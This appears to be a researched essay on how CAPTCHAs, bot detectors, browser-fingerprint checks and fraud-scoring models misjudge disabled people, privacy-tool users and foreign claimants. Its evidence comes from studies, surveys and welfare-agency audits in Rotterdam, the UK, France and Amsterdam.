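Several companies argue that invisible checks discriminate against disabled people. Friendly Captcha's *reCAPTCHA Accessibility* claims that screen readers, switch controls, eye trackers and voice navigation all look abnormal to reCAPTCHA v3, and that slow interaction and blocked cookies lower the score further. A11yBoost's *Are CAPTCHA systems failing accessibility* makes a similar claim. Neither provides measurements, and Friendly Captcha sells a rival product. Before either page appeared, Soper (2018) asked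 on a reCAPTCHA discussion forum, in *Recaptcha v3 Accessibility with screen readers*, whether people who tab through a page would get low scores.

The mechanism is plausible and fits the 2020 Padua results, but Gaggi's later results contradict it for blind and low-vision people. There seem to be no figures for or against it for people who use switches, eye trackers or voice control. Pope Tech's *CAPTCHA challenges aren't accessible but your website can be accessible and secure* (2022) claims that keyboard and screen-reader users are more likely to fail the v2 checkbox. The evidence for that claim is stronger, since both Padua studies found something similar for visually impaired users.

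Sources also disagree about what happens to people with low scores. Friendly Captcha says that Google recommends v2 as the fallback, which would bring the picture puzzle back for these people. W3C instead quotes Google as advising a second check that suits the site, such as two-factor authentication, or review by a moderator. Google's threshold-based key type now lets a site combine an invisible score with a puzzle, so two people with the same low score may face different obstacles on different sites.

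### The puzzle behind the score

Sivakorn and Gottlieb report that an automated solver passed 92.6% of 500 real reCAPTCHA sessions, so the puzzle now does little to stop bots but still blocks people who cannot see it.

The audio alternative is a weak substitute. Google instructs screen-reader users to press a play button, type the numbers they hear and start again with a new recording if they make a mistake. The screen reader may be talking at the same time. W3C points out that a listener who misses part of a recording has to replay it or start a new one, whereas a picture stays in view. It also reports that v2 sometimes withholds the audio altogether, with a message that the user's computer or network "may be sending automated queries". A blind person can therefore be given a puzzle because they are suspected of being a bot, then be denied the only version they could solve for the same reason.

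Deafblind people cannot use either version. The New Zealand Government warns in its guidance that v2's combination of pictures and audio blocks their access. Of the 1,780 people who answered WebAIM's 2026 survey of screen-reader users, 115 were blind and also deaf or hard of hearing.

Website owners can do little about the puzzle's accessibility problems. *Accessibility barriers in reCAPTCHA v2* (WebdevUTRGV, 2026), a web developer's post on a Google forum, lists problems inside Google's widget that the sites embedding it cannot fix, including errors signalled only by colour and inconsistent keyboard focus when the puzzle opens or closes.

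Google's newest challenge, introduced with Fraud Defense, asks people to scan a QR code to prove that a human is present. Zhen's announcement doesn't mention accessibility. Friendly Captcha objects that some people don't own a smartphone, but this matters less for screen-reader users than for other groups, since 92% of WebAIM's 2026 respondents used a screen reader on a mobile device. Friendly Captcha also objects that people have to find the code and hold a camera steady on it, which is a more serious problem for blind people and people with a tremor.

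WebAIM (2024) asked 1,539 people, mostly screen-reader users, to choose the three most problematic things on the web from a list. CAPTCHA came first by a notable margin, and disabled respondents were twice as likely to choose it as non-disabled ones. The order of the list has barely changed in 14 years. However, the survey described a CAPTCHA as an image of text, so the answers mostly reflect how hard the puzzles are, not how often software wrongly decides that someone needs one. Later reports often rely on the same data. For example, *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (accessibilite.public.lu, 2025) cites this survey when it calls CAPTCHAs "still the number one accessibility issue" for screen-reader users. The 2026 edition of the survey didn't repeat the question.

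### Groups without measurements

Nobody seems to have published a test in 2025 or 2026 comparing how often bot detectors wrongly flag motor-impaired, deafblind or neurodivergent people with how often they wrongly flag others. The nearest recent study is *ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026), which compared a thermal-camera check with reCAPTCHA. It recruited 50 volunteers and describes 20 as "visually challenged", but its results compare people with and without glasses. It measured how quickly and accurately people completed each check, so it can't show whom reCAPTCHA would have challenged in normal use.

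For these groups, the literature mostly predicts which puzzles will be difficult. W3C expects logic puzzles to exclude people with learning and cognitive disabilities, and argues that any check designed around repeated attempts is a barrier for people with anxiety disorders. Hecks, in *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA*, expects sliding puzzles to be hard for people with hand tremors. These predictions are reasonable, but they concern the fallback check and leave open whether autistic or dyslexic people, for instance, are more likely to reach it.

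This is hard to test partly because the available samples are small. WebAIM's 2026 survey reached only 33 screen-reader users with a motor disability. Even if a test wrongly flagged none of them, the true rate of wrongful flags among such users could still be almost 9%. With the survey's 115 deafblind respondents, it could still be about 2.6%. A useful test would have to recruit through organisations for people with motor impairments, much as Gaggi did through associations for visually impaired people.

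The results also apply only loosely to AI assistants. The check that may stop someone from opening ChatGPT comes from Cloudflare, whose models and thresholds differ from Google's. Hecks recommends Cloudflare's Turnstile, a mostly invisible check, as an alternative to puzzles, but cites no tests of it with disabled users. Cloudflare's detectors can record some of the same signals as reCAPTCHA, so the Padua experiment would be worth running on them.

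### People who send an AI agent instead

Some disabled people may soon ask AI agents to operate websites for them instead of using a mouse, keyboard or screen reader. This could help most on badly built pages, such as those with unlabelled form fields. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60.1% of screen-reader users commonly used AI to describe images and 40.6% used it for guidance in performing an online task. Only 8.2% reported none of the listed uses. The survey didn't ask about agents that click and type, which go further than guidance.

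An agent acting for a blind customer is automated, but the request comes from a legitimate user. Most detectors have no category for this because, according to Choudhary and colleagues, deployed systems treat every visitor as either a human or a bot. They trained four such detectors on humans and simulated bots, then tested them on 1,025 recordings of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, operating a browser. Two neural networks classified 39.1% and 34.5% of the sessions as human, a third detector classified 30% as human, and the fourth classified none as human. The same customer's agent might therefore get through about four times in ten on one website and never on another, and the customer could not find out why.

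When Choudhary and colleagues added "AI agent" as a third category, their detectors recognised every agent in all 30 test runs. But recognising an agent doesn't reveal who sent it. Fraud Defense now allows sites to block or admit visitors by risk score, type of automation and agent identity, and Zhen says it can also connect agents to human identities. A site that blocks all undeclared agents will block a blind person's agent along with a ticket scalper's. If the site instead uses the QR code to ask for a human, the blind person may have to complete the kind of visual task that led them to use an agent.

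The third category could also create a new kind of false positive. Some voice-control and switch users may click without the small pointer movements whose absence identified the agents. A detector could label these users as agents, and a site might then ask them for an agent's credentials, which they don't have. How often this would happen is unknown.

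## Does protecting one's privacy make a person look like a bot?

Privacy tools can make a person look like a bot, but some do so far more than others. The only study that tested several of them against the same detector found that it flagged no visits from browsers with ad blockers and every visit from Tor Browser, which hides both its user's location and the details of their device. Much less is known about AI assistants. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that a VPN may be why they can't get in, but nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

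### Why hiding resembles automation

A script on a web page can read details such as screen size, fonts, graphics chip and number of processor cores without the user logging in. Together these details form a *browser fingerprint*. Advertisers use fingerprints to follow people from site to site, while bot detectors mostly check whether the details are consistent, because a bot that pretends to be an iPhone often gets some of them wrong.

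Castle, a company that sells fraud detection, describes how privacy tools interfere with this check. An ad blocker may stop the detector's script from running, which makes the browser look like a simple bot that can't run scripts. Privacy browsers alter or withhold some details. Small browsers built from Firefox's code often identify themselves as Firefox but lack some of its features.

Tor and VPN users also share each network address with many other people, and abuse by one of them makes the others look suspicious. Tor passes traffic through a chain of volunteers' computers, so a website sees only the address of the last one, called the exit. Some operators add crude rules of their own. Castle gives the example of a rule that blocks any session using more than two addresses in five minutes, which could also block someone whose phone moves between networks.

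People who delete their cookies also look like new visitors to each site. This matters for reCAPTCHA v2, which uses Google's cookies. In Gaggi's study, people logged in to Google passed it more often.

### When the clock contradicts the address

An honest person can fail a time-zone check, for example. The site looks up the visitor's network address in a location database and works out the local time there. A script then reads the browser's time zone, which normally comes from the computer's settings, and the site compares the two. The table shows the results for someone in Paris in January, as differences from UTC, the world's reference time.

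| What the person uses | Time zone of the network address | Time zone the browser reports | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary browser, no VPN | UTC+1 | UTC+1 | Match |
| Same browser, VPN server in Berlin | UTC+1 | UTC+1 | Match |
| Same browser, VPN server in New York | UTC−5 | UTC+1 | Six hours apart |
| LibreWolf, no VPN | UTC+1 | UTC | One hour apart |
| Tor Browser, exit in Germany | UTC+1 | UTC | One hour apart |

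LibreWolf is a version of Firefox with strict privacy defaults. When Castle tested it in France, it reported Iceland's time zone. A Firefox setting called resistFingerprinting causes this by giving all its users the same time zone so that sites can't tell them apart. Tor Browser works the same way. The protection depends on reporting a time zone that is wrong for most users.

Detectors check whether a browser's time zone matches the location of its network address because the check catches bots. For *FP-Inconsistent*, Venugopalan, Wang and colleagues (2024) bought traffic from sellers of fake website visits, one of whom promised visitors from Europe. The network address fitted a European time zone in 99.8% of that seller's requests, but the browser's clock did in only 56%. A rule against mismatches would have caught more than 40% of that seller's requests.

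### How three detectors treated Tor and Brave

Venugopalan and colleagues gave each seller a different secret web address, so they knew that every visitor was a bot. They received 507,080 requests from 20 sellers in late 2023. Two commercial detectors, DataDome and BotD, caught 55% and 47% of the requests. The researchers then wrote rules to flag impossible combinations, such as an iPhone without a touch screen, and contradictions over time, such as a device whose number of processor cores changes. The rules caught nearly half of the requests that each commercial detector had missed.

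To test the rules on honest visitors, the researchers shared another secret address with students at their university. The rules flagged 3.16% of 2,206 requests, or about 70. The researchers suspect that the students who sent the flagged requests were experimenting with tools that disguise the browser. If so, most of these errors affected people who were altering their browser fingerprints.

They also sent 300 requests of their own from a Mac, a Linux computer, an iPad and an Android phone, using a range of privacy tools. The rules flagged no requests from Safari or from Chrome with either of two ad blockers. The rules look for details that conflict, and a blocked script supplies no details to compare, so this result is consistent with Castle.

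The rules flagged every request from Tor Browser because of the time-zone mismatch. Brave, a browser that reports false values for memory and processor cores, did better because each value was plausible. But Brave kept its cookies between requests while the values changed, so one device seemed to have several different processors. Someone who deleted their cookies would have avoided that contradiction.

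Of the commercial detectors, BotD flagged no requests from Tor or Brave, while DataDome flagged every Tor request and 41% of the Brave requests. A regular Brave user would probably be flagged more often than that on a site using DataDome, because it flagged every request after roughly the first ten from each device. But the test was small, and the paper gives no DataDome figure for an ordinary browser sending as many requests, so the repeated loading may have contributed to the flagging.

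DataDome advertises a false-positive rate of 0.01%. If it flags all Tor traffic elsewhere too, that rate can be true only on sites where Tor accounts for at most one in 10,000 legitimate requests, or if the company excludes Tor users from the calculation.

### Does a small market share excuse the errors?

Venugopalan and colleagues accept the errors on Tor partly because Tor probably has less than 1% of the browser market. They add that most websites block Tor anyway and that a site can show a CAPTCHA instead of blocking the visitor. They make a similar point about Brave, whose share they put at 1%.

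The argument from market share is stronger than it may sound. Suppose a site receives 100,000 requests, of which 57% come from bots (Cloudflare's estimate for the whole web). A time-zone rule catches 44% of the bots, as it would have for the seller of "European" visitors, and 1% of the honest requests come from Tor. The rule flags about 25,000 bot requests and 430 from honest Tor users, so about 98% of the requests it flags come from bots. Because Tor Browser makes its users look alike, even a better model may be unable to separate the honest ones from bots using Tor. Tor users can also often switch to another browser, whereas a blind person can't do without a screen reader.

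However, Tor's small share of users only keeps the total number of errors small. Each Tor user in this example still has a 100% chance of being wrongly flagged. If rarity excused that, it would also excuse a detector that flagged every switch user. Tor users differ from switch users because they chose their tool and usually have an alternative, so the argument depends more on choice than on market share. It is weaker for people who use Tor because someone is watching them.

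Tor's share of users is also uncertain, because Tor Browser presents itself as Firefox and ordinary browser counts can easily miss it. *Understanding Tor Usage with Privacy-Preserving Measurement* (Mani and Wilson-Brown, 2018) estimated that Tor had about 8 million daily users, four times as many as researchers had believed.

In 2015, 3.67% of the 1,000 most popular websites blocked Tor's known exits, according to research by Khattak and colleagues cited in *Are anonymity-seekers just like everybody else?* (2019). Sites may have become stricter since then, but the claim that most websites block Tor has weak support. The 2019 paper also reports that 99.74% of about three million email complaints to one group of exit operators concerned copyright, which has little to do with fake accounts.

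The CAPTCHA remedy would help Tor users, but less than it would help other people. Venugopalan and colleagues suggest storing the result in a cookie so that people rarely have to repeat the test. Tor Browser deletes its cookies when the user closes it, so a Tor user would have to take the test again after reopening the browser.

Fingerprint protection is also spreading to ordinary browsers. According to Mozilla's *Firefox expands fingerprint protections*, new defences arrived first in private windows and strict mode, and Mozilla was working to turn them on by default. Mozilla's *Fingerprinting* shows that by April 2026 some of them were on by default in Firefox's test version. Mozilla's approach may cause fewer errors than Brave's because Firefox reports the same standard number of processor cores for many users, rather than a number that keeps changing. Mozilla's *Firefox Security Privacy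 Newsletter 2025 Q3* (2025) reports that such standard values helped cut the share of Firefox users who look unique from about 35% to 20%.

### The dispute over Turnstile and hidden graphics

In May 2026 the developer of a small browser called BadWolf complained that Cloudflare's Turnstile check had been looping for about a week, locking the browser out of many sites. The post, hacktivis.me's *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL* (2026), attributes the problem to WebGL, a browser feature for drawing 3D graphics that can also reveal the make of the graphics chip. Cloudflare's test page labelled the browser's WebGL information "spoofed". On that page, Cloudflare said tools that block or randomise fingerprinting "make your browser look like a bot trying to hide its identity", and advised temporarily allowing fingerprinting for the site. The developer concluded that Cloudflare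 had banned every browser built on the same engine, WebKitGTK, and that the company's only possible motive was tracking. Cloudflare doesn't seem to have replied.

Other users' experiences don't fit that conclusion well. In the Hacker News discussion that HypnoticOcelot started, the commenter gruez reported passing in Firefox with WebGL off, resistFingerprinting on and a VPN, and also in Tor Browser. Another commenter failed on an Android phone with resistFingerprinting on, but passed with a milder Firefox setting. A user on the Privacy Guides forum, in a thread also titled *Cloudflare Turnstile requiring fingerprintable WebGL*, reported no trouble on any Cloudflare site with Mullvad Browser, which has strong fingerprinting protection. The BadWolf developer's copy of Firefox also passed with resistFingerprinting on, with only a warning about randomised images.

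Turnstile did not refuse everyone who hid their graphics details. The reports are consistent with Turnstile combining many signals into a score, where hiding graphics details counts against a visitor and using an unusual browser counts further. That would explain why BadWolf failed where Firefox passed. The commenter gruez guessed instead that BadWolf failed because of its engine's unusual fingerprint, not WebGL. The reports come from a handful of volunteers with different devices and networks, so they aren't enough to estimate how many people the check stops.

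A poster on the Privacy Guides forum also pointed out that naming a real graphics chip instead of an obviously made-up one is enough to pass the test. A bot's author can easily do this, but people who use a standard privacy setting are less likely to, so the test may block them more often than it blocks competent bots.

Similar failures have happened before. In 2024, dundir reported in *privacy.resistFingerprint breaks Cloudflare Verification* that the setting caused endless Cloudflare checks in Firefox 128, a problem that seemed to have begun about two months earlier. Mozilla's staff couldn't reproduce it on three machines, and then the checks began to pass, apparently because Cloudflare had changed something. tom_mozilla had described the same problem in Firefox 94 in *privacy.resistFingerprinting makes Cloudflare DDoS protection loop forever*. After a complaint from Linux users in *Tell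 HN*, a member of the Turnstile team acknowledged a false positive and removed the signal responsible.

Makers of small browsers may wait longer for a correction. Slashdot's *Cloudflare Accused of Blocking Niche Browsers* reported in March 2025 that Cloudflare had fixed earlier blocks of such browsers within a week, but the latest had lasted more than six weeks. Cloudflare had asked the developers to sign non-disclosure agreements. The maintainer of Cromite, a privacy-focused Android browser, refused a similar condition, according to a commenter in the Hacker News discussion.

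People can lose access to important sites. Poley (2024) told the developers of Safari's engine that he couldn't open a burns hospital's website, which held patient records, while two of Safari's privacy protections were on. He suspected Cloudflare's check, but his report alone doesn't establish the cause.

### What Firefox's CAPTCHA counts leave out

Mozilla has the data to compare how often people with and without privacy protections see CAPTCHAs. In *Track the amount of Captchas caused by fingerprinting protections*, a request to Mozilla's developers, tschuster worried that new protections would bring users more CAPTCHAs, as Mozilla knew its resistFingerprinting setting did. Firefox therefore began counting CAPTCHAs and recording the user's privacy settings with each count.

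The figures in Mozilla's *Firefox's CAPTCHA Detection* cover only ordinary windows with the standard protection level:

| Check | Result in Firefox at standard settings |
|---|---|
| Turnstile | 98.7% of completed checks succeeded |
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 59.5% of completed checks needed no puzzle |
| DataDome | 48.3% of puzzles shown were solved, and up to 66.5% of solved puzzles ended in a block |

DataDome blocked only about six in every million page loads. It shows its puzzle only to visitors it has already flagged as suspicious, and the developers could reliably trigger it only by using Tor with resistFingerprinting on. Solving the puzzle was often not enough to get those visitors through.

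The same document includes the question of whether success rates differ significantly between the standard and strict settings, but doesn't answer it. Even an answer based on Mozilla's counts would leave out some of the people most likely to have trouble, such as users of LibreWolf, which removes the reporting system that sends those counts.

### VPN users and AI assistants

*Cloudflare Turnstile on ChatGPT goes way beyond browser fingerprinting* (Septryana, 2026) summarises another researcher's analysis of 377 copies of the Turnstile program that ChatGPT ran whenever a user sent a message. The program collected about 55 properties, including the graphics chip, fonts, network address, city and region, and whether ChatGPT's own page had loaded properly. Privacy tools hide many of these details. The analysis does not show how much each one counted or how many people failed.

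OpenAI's login help tells people stuck in these checks to allow scripts and cookies and to disable blockers that interfere, according to the security company Penligent's blog. It also advises people on managed networks to ask their IT department to let Cloudflare's checks through.

A company may refuse VPN users because of its location rules rather than because a bot detector misjudged them. AI companies don't offer their assistants in every country, and a VPN can make someone in an excluded country appear to be elsewhere. A company that refuses all VPN addresses for this reason also turns away people in permitted countries, even if it identifies the VPNs correctly. A more accurate bot detector wouldn't let those people in. They would need a different policy or another way to show where they are.

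The two kinds of refusal can look identical from outside. OpenAI's explanation for blocked users, a VPN or a "high-risk area", could cover either. A company that shows a puzzle probably suspects a bot, because solving one doesn't prove which country someone is in. For outright refusals, a tester could connect through VPN servers in several countries while keeping the browser the same. If only servers in excluded countries failed, a regional rule would be the likely cause. If servers in permitted countries failed too, the cause would more likely be a general ban on VPNs or the bad reputation of their addresses. No published test of an AI assistant seems to have done this. *ICLab* (2019), which measured internet censorship partly through VPNs, similarly had to avoid mistaking websites' refusal of VPN users for censorship.

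## Do systems that score people for fraud or cheating misjudge atypical behaviour?

Some fraud scores flag certain groups far more often than others, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of how often a bank, card processor or AI company flags disabled and non-disabled customers. The best evidence comes from European welfare agencies, some of which have let outsiders examine their scoring models. Rotterdam's model put a much heavier burden on people with poor Dutch, and the UK's put a much heavier burden on foreign nationals. However, the UK model flagged claimants who reported an illness less often than other claimants.

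### What a fraud check can learn from typing

A payment fraud score is based mainly on details of the transaction, such as the amount, the card's country, the device, and the number of recent payment attempts with the card. Some companies also use behavioural biometrics, which Stripe recommends for sign-ups.

The raw data for typing are the times at which each key is pressed and released. *Keystroke Biometrics as a Tool for the Early Diagnosis and Clinical Assessment* derives four intervals from them. Suppose someone presses one key at 0 milliseconds and releases it at 100, then presses the next at 180 and releases it at 290. The hold times are 100 and 110 milliseconds, and the gap between releasing the first key and pressing the second is 80. The time from press to press is 180, and from release to release 190. Software then computes the averages of these intervals and how much they vary.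 *Behavioural Analytics* (2018), which discusses log-in checks for banking, describes similar measurements for phones, using the length of each touch and the time between touches.

Hesitation can also raise a fraud score. Most people type their own name and birthday fluently, but a thief copying someone else's from a list may pause to look. A dyslexic person may also pause to check each letter.

These measurements are too unreliable to use alone. *Intrusion Detection Using Mouse Dynamics* (2018) cites an error rate of about 5% for typing checks and says companies accept them only alongside a more secure method. Published error rates also need careful reading, because *Behavioural Analytics* uses "false positive" for an impostor the system lets in and "false negative" for a genuine user it locks out.

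Some people produce no usable typing. *Evaluation Scheme to Analyze Keystroke Dynamics Methods* (2024) gives the example of a blind or hands-free person whose voice assistant enters the text. The same is true of people who use a password manager because they prefer not to type passwords.

### Unusual for you, or unusual for everyone

Software can compare a session with the same customer's past behaviour or with the behaviour of customers in general. In a made-up example, customers hold keys down for 100 milliseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20, and a man with stiff fingers averages 160. He is three standard deviations above the average, so software that compares him with other customers could flag him on every visit. His typing would look normal if the software compared it with his own past sessions instead.

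A personal baseline therefore protects people who are consistently unusual, but it needs a history, which new customers don't have. It also works less well for people whose condition fluctuates. If the software allows customers to drift 45 milliseconds from their own average, someone whose session averages have a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds will exceed the limit in about 0.3% of sessions. Someone whose symptoms come and go, and whose standard deviation is 30 milliseconds, will exceed it in about 13%. The software could learn a wider limit for that customer, but this would make it easier for a thief to pass as them.

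Healthy people's typing also changes when they are groggy after waking. *Psychomotor Impairment Detection via Finger Interactions with a Computer Keyboard During Natural Typing* (Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues, 2015) reports a test on 14 healthy people in which a classifier detected this grogginess from key-hold times with an AUC above 0.9. AUC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen affected example higher than an unaffected one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

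### Typing with Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease slows movement, stiffens muscles and often causes tremor. Medical researchers have tried to detect it from ordinary typing, which makes it the best-studied example of how illness changes the way people type.

*Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* describes the neuroQWERTY method. Patients and healthy volunteers with similar typing skills and education typed in a word processor while software recorded how long they held each key, but not which key it was. The software computed seven features for each time window, four describing the spread of hold times and three describing their variability. A model trained on other people's typing converted the features into a score.

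*High-accuracy detection of early Parkinson's Disease using multiple characteristics of finger movement* analysed the typing of 103 people, 32 of whom had mild Parkinson's. Using fewer than 400 words of typing, its models identified 92% to 100% of early patients and correctly classified 95% to 100% of the healthy group. The models could not distinguish Parkinson's from other movement conditions, which suggests that people with those conditions may show similar changes in their typing.

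Accuracy is lower across the wider literature. A meta-analysis, *Diagnostic accuracy of keystroke dynamics as digital biomarkers for fine motor decline*, pooled 29 models for Parkinson's and found that they identified 86% of patients and cleared 83% of healthy people, though results varied widely between studies. Results are weaker for typing at home, which is closer to the conditions of a fraud check. *Screening of Parkinsonian subtle fine-motor impairment from touchscreen typing via deep learning* cites an AUC of 0.83 in the clinic and 0.76 at home for a method based on how long keys are held down. *Systematic Review Looking at the Use of Technology to Measure Free-Living Symptom and Activity Outcomes* reports that neuroQWERTY identified 73% of patients and cleared 69% of healthy people when used at home.

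So Parkinson's changes the signals that behavioural biometrics use, although many patients type much like healthy people. None of these studies tested a fraud check, so they don't show how often one would wrongly flag a patient. The researchers trained their models to detect Parkinson's, while a fraud model is meant to detect thieves or bots and may give hold times little weight.

### Language as a risk factor in Rotterdam

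Banks and card processors publish little about their errors, so the closest evidence comes from welfare agencies. Between 2017 and 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by risk and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people in an average year. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model, its code and, because of a mistake by the city, its training data. The model's 315 inputs included age, language skills and caseworkers' impressions of recipients.

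To isolate the effect of language, the journalists made two copies of the training data, one in which everyone spoke poor Dutch and one in which everyone spoke it well. The model was about 2.2 times as likely to flag people in the poor-Dutch copy. Caseworkers also wrote fewer comments about the attitude of people with weak Dutch, and when the journalists tested a profile of a migrant worker, the missing comments slightly raised the score.

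This experiment changed only the language fields for each person, so the rise in scores came from those fields. It doesn't give a false-positive rate, because the city withheld the records of who had broken the rules. It also used the training data, in which about half the people had broken a rule, compared with 21% in a random sample.

Rotterdam's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection. If that means it found rule-breakers one and a half times as often, about 32% of the people it flagged had broken a rule, often unintentionally, and the other 68% had not. Some investigations involved home visits in which officials reportedly counted toothbrushes.

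Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had reached similar conclusions. It had changed the inputs four times before suspending the model in 2021. The city concluded that the language fields were an unacceptable stand-in for migrant background. It also pointed out that some Dutch-born residents have low literacy. The fields could therefore have counted against native speakers who struggle to read and write, too.

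### Nationality and illness in the UK

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit, its main working-age benefit. Staff review the requests scored as high-risk and decide whether to pay, without being told that the model referred them. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares how often the model referred requests from different groups in the year to March 2025, and how often staff then refused payment. DWP counts a referral as correct if staff refused payment.

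DWP published ratios between groups, but not the percentages needed to calculate false-positive rates. The last column below estimates how many times as likely each group was to be wrongly referred. It relies on an assumption, not made by DWP, that 30% of referrals in the comparison group were correct.

| Group and comparison | Referred | Referral correct | Wrongly referred (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
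| Non-UK nationals, compared with UK nationals | 2.27 times | 0.97 times | 2.3 times |
| Aged 55–65, compared with 35–44 | 2.80 times | 0.58 times | 3.3 times |
| Reported an illness, compared with no reported illness | 0.37 times | 0.55 times | 0.4 times |
| Couples, compared with single claimants | 0.83 times | 0.24 times | 1.1 times |

Referrals were about equally likely to be correct for UK and non-UK nationals, but non-UK nationals faced more than twice as many wrongful referrals per claimant. Chouldechova described this conflict between fairness measures. A low referral rate can also mislead. DWP called the result for couples "consistent" because both ratios were below 1, but so few of their referrals were correct that couples may have been wrongly referred slightly more often than single people.

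Claimants who reported an illness were probably wrongly referred less often than others. The reverse would be true only if over 79% of referrals of other claimants were correct, which is unlikely for a model that finds fraud about three times as often as a random check. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported statistically significant disparities by disability and other characteristics in an earlier analysis, from February 2024. In the 2025 figures, the disparity favoured claimants who reported an illness, although their referrals were only about half as likely to be correct as those of other claimants.

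These figures don't measure disability in the legal sense, because the question about illness is broader and too few referred claimants answered the optional equality questions. They also count a refused payment as fraud, so when staff wrongly refuse an honest person, that counts as a success for the model. Amnesty International, quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, argued that DWP may have built systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

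DWP decided to keep the model and retrain it. It argued that a person always makes the decision and that legitimate claimants referred by the model waited a median of one extra day for their money. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, closed an inquiry into the model. The IMA explains in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that it was assured by confidential data that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. This is compatible with the 2.27 ratio, because other details of a claim can stand in for nationality, so it doesn't settle whether honest foreign nationals face more checks.

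### Disability benefits in France

France's family benefits agency, CNAF, scores more than 13 million households for the risk of a long-running overpayment of at least €600. *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm*, published in January 2026 by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net, lists disability benefits among the factors that raise the score. The group and other organisations are challenging the system in court.

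That isn't true of the model that CNAF began using the same month. According to CNAF's *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), the agency considered variables for disability benefits but dropped them because they did not improve prediction enough. It excluded sex, address and nationality at the start, along with behavioural data such as log-ins and phone calls. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), the campaigners' court filing ten days later, reviews the new model's variables and does not list disability benefits among those that raise the score. The group had lists of variables from the 2010 and 2014 versions but was still asking for the 2018 version, which CNAF used until January.

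Removing a variable doesn't necessarily remove the burden. According to the filing, an internal CNAF study found that households receiving an allowance for a disabled child were over-represented among the top 5% of scores under both the old and new models. A likely reason is that the score rises with the total benefits a household receives. The filing doesn't list recipients of the allowance for disabled adults among the over-represented groups.

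The clearest figures are for lone parents. CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d'un groupe de travail du comité d'éthique* (2025) reports that 31% of lone-parent households had a long overpayment, compared with 18% of all households, and that lone parents accounted for 27% of such overpayments, which implies that they make up about 16% of households. In the old model, they made up 43% of the top 5% of scores and 49% of the top 1%. Lone parents really were more likely to have long overpayments, but the difference in scrutiny was much larger than the difference in risk because CNAF checks the highest scores first. CNAF's ethics group recommended repeating the analysis for disability and nationality.

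CNAF's model avoids one of Rotterdam's problems because it was trained on 12,000 randomly selected households instead of people whom officials already suspected. In the court filing, the campaigners quote CNAF as saying that the internal study was not reliable or significant, and that CNAF's targeting tends "by construction" to affect poorer households more. CNAF also argued that the household details it uses are essential for calculating benefits. The campaigners answer that needing a detail to calculate a payment doesn't justify using it to choose whom to investigate.

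A Danish model comes closer to scoring atypical behaviour directly. It estimates whether people who claim benefits as single really live alone, and GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns as one of the model's inputs. People interviewed by Amnesty described the fear that investigations cause, but the interviews don't provide an error rate.

### Amsterdam's attempt to equalise the errors

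Amsterdam tried to fix these problems before using its Smart Check model on real applicants. The model used 15 features, excluding gender and ethnic background, to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes how the city tested the model on past applications and then gave the journalists aggregate results for several groups.

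The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged. In the first version, this share was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones, making it about 30% higher for non-Dutch applicants. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, the false-positive rate was about 70% higher for non-Dutch applicants, at 43.9% compared with 25.9%. However, a smaller share of the flags on non-Dutch applicants were wrong, at 33.3% compared with 39.6% for Dutch applicants.

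The City of Amsterdam then changed how much weight the model gave to different training examples. This nearly removed the gap between applicants with Western and non-Western nationalities, but it widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants. The city announced that the model treated groups more equally than the city's existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias reversed, and the model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations but did not find problems noticeably more often than caseworkers had. The city abandoned it that November. Neither the city nor the journalists tested how it treated disabled applicants, so even this unusually open project provides no evidence about them.

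### Exam monitoring

Exam-monitoring software watches students through a webcam during online tests and flags events for a teacher to review, such as a student looking away from the screen or leaving the frame, or a second face appearing. Disabled students have objected that it treats tics, restlessness, reading aloud and medical breaks as signs of cheating. Their accounts describe plausible ways for the software to fail and the stress of trying to sit still, but they can't establish how often it flags disabled students compared with others, and no published study seems to have measured this.

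*Racial, Skin Tone, and Sex Disparities in Automated Proctoring Software* (Yoder-Himes and colleagues, 2022) found that one product flagged students with darker skin more often, and women with the darkest skin most of all. The likely cause is faulty face detection rather than misjudgement of unusual movement.

Another experiment raises doubts about whether the software catches cheaters. In *On the Efficacy of Online Proctoring using Proctorio* (2021), Bergmans and colleagues had 30 students take a monitored test and asked six of them to cheat. The software flagged none of the six. With so few cheaters, its true detection rate could be as high as about 39%, but a school would need better evidence than this to justify even a modest number of wrongful flags.

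### Paying for and using an AI assistant

The Parkinson's studies are most relevant to sign-up, where an AI company has no record of a newcomer's usual behaviour and can only compare them with other people. Cloudflare's Precursor also records the timing of keystrokes, so illness could affect its data too. Companies could test this cheaply by running their classifiers on recordings of patients and healthy volunteers typing, like the ones the medical researchers collected.

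The welfare ratios don't transfer directly, because benefit agencies score income, family and housing, which an AI company usually doesn't know. The effect of concentrating checks on the highest scores does transfer, as does the possibility that a score burdens foreign customers without using their nationality. A payment score could do this if it uses signs such as a card issued abroad or a billing address that doesn't match the network address. Welfare agencies usually have staff review a case before they refuse money, while Stripe by default blocks the riskiest payments automatically. An honest customer may therefore lose access immediately, though over a much smaller sum.

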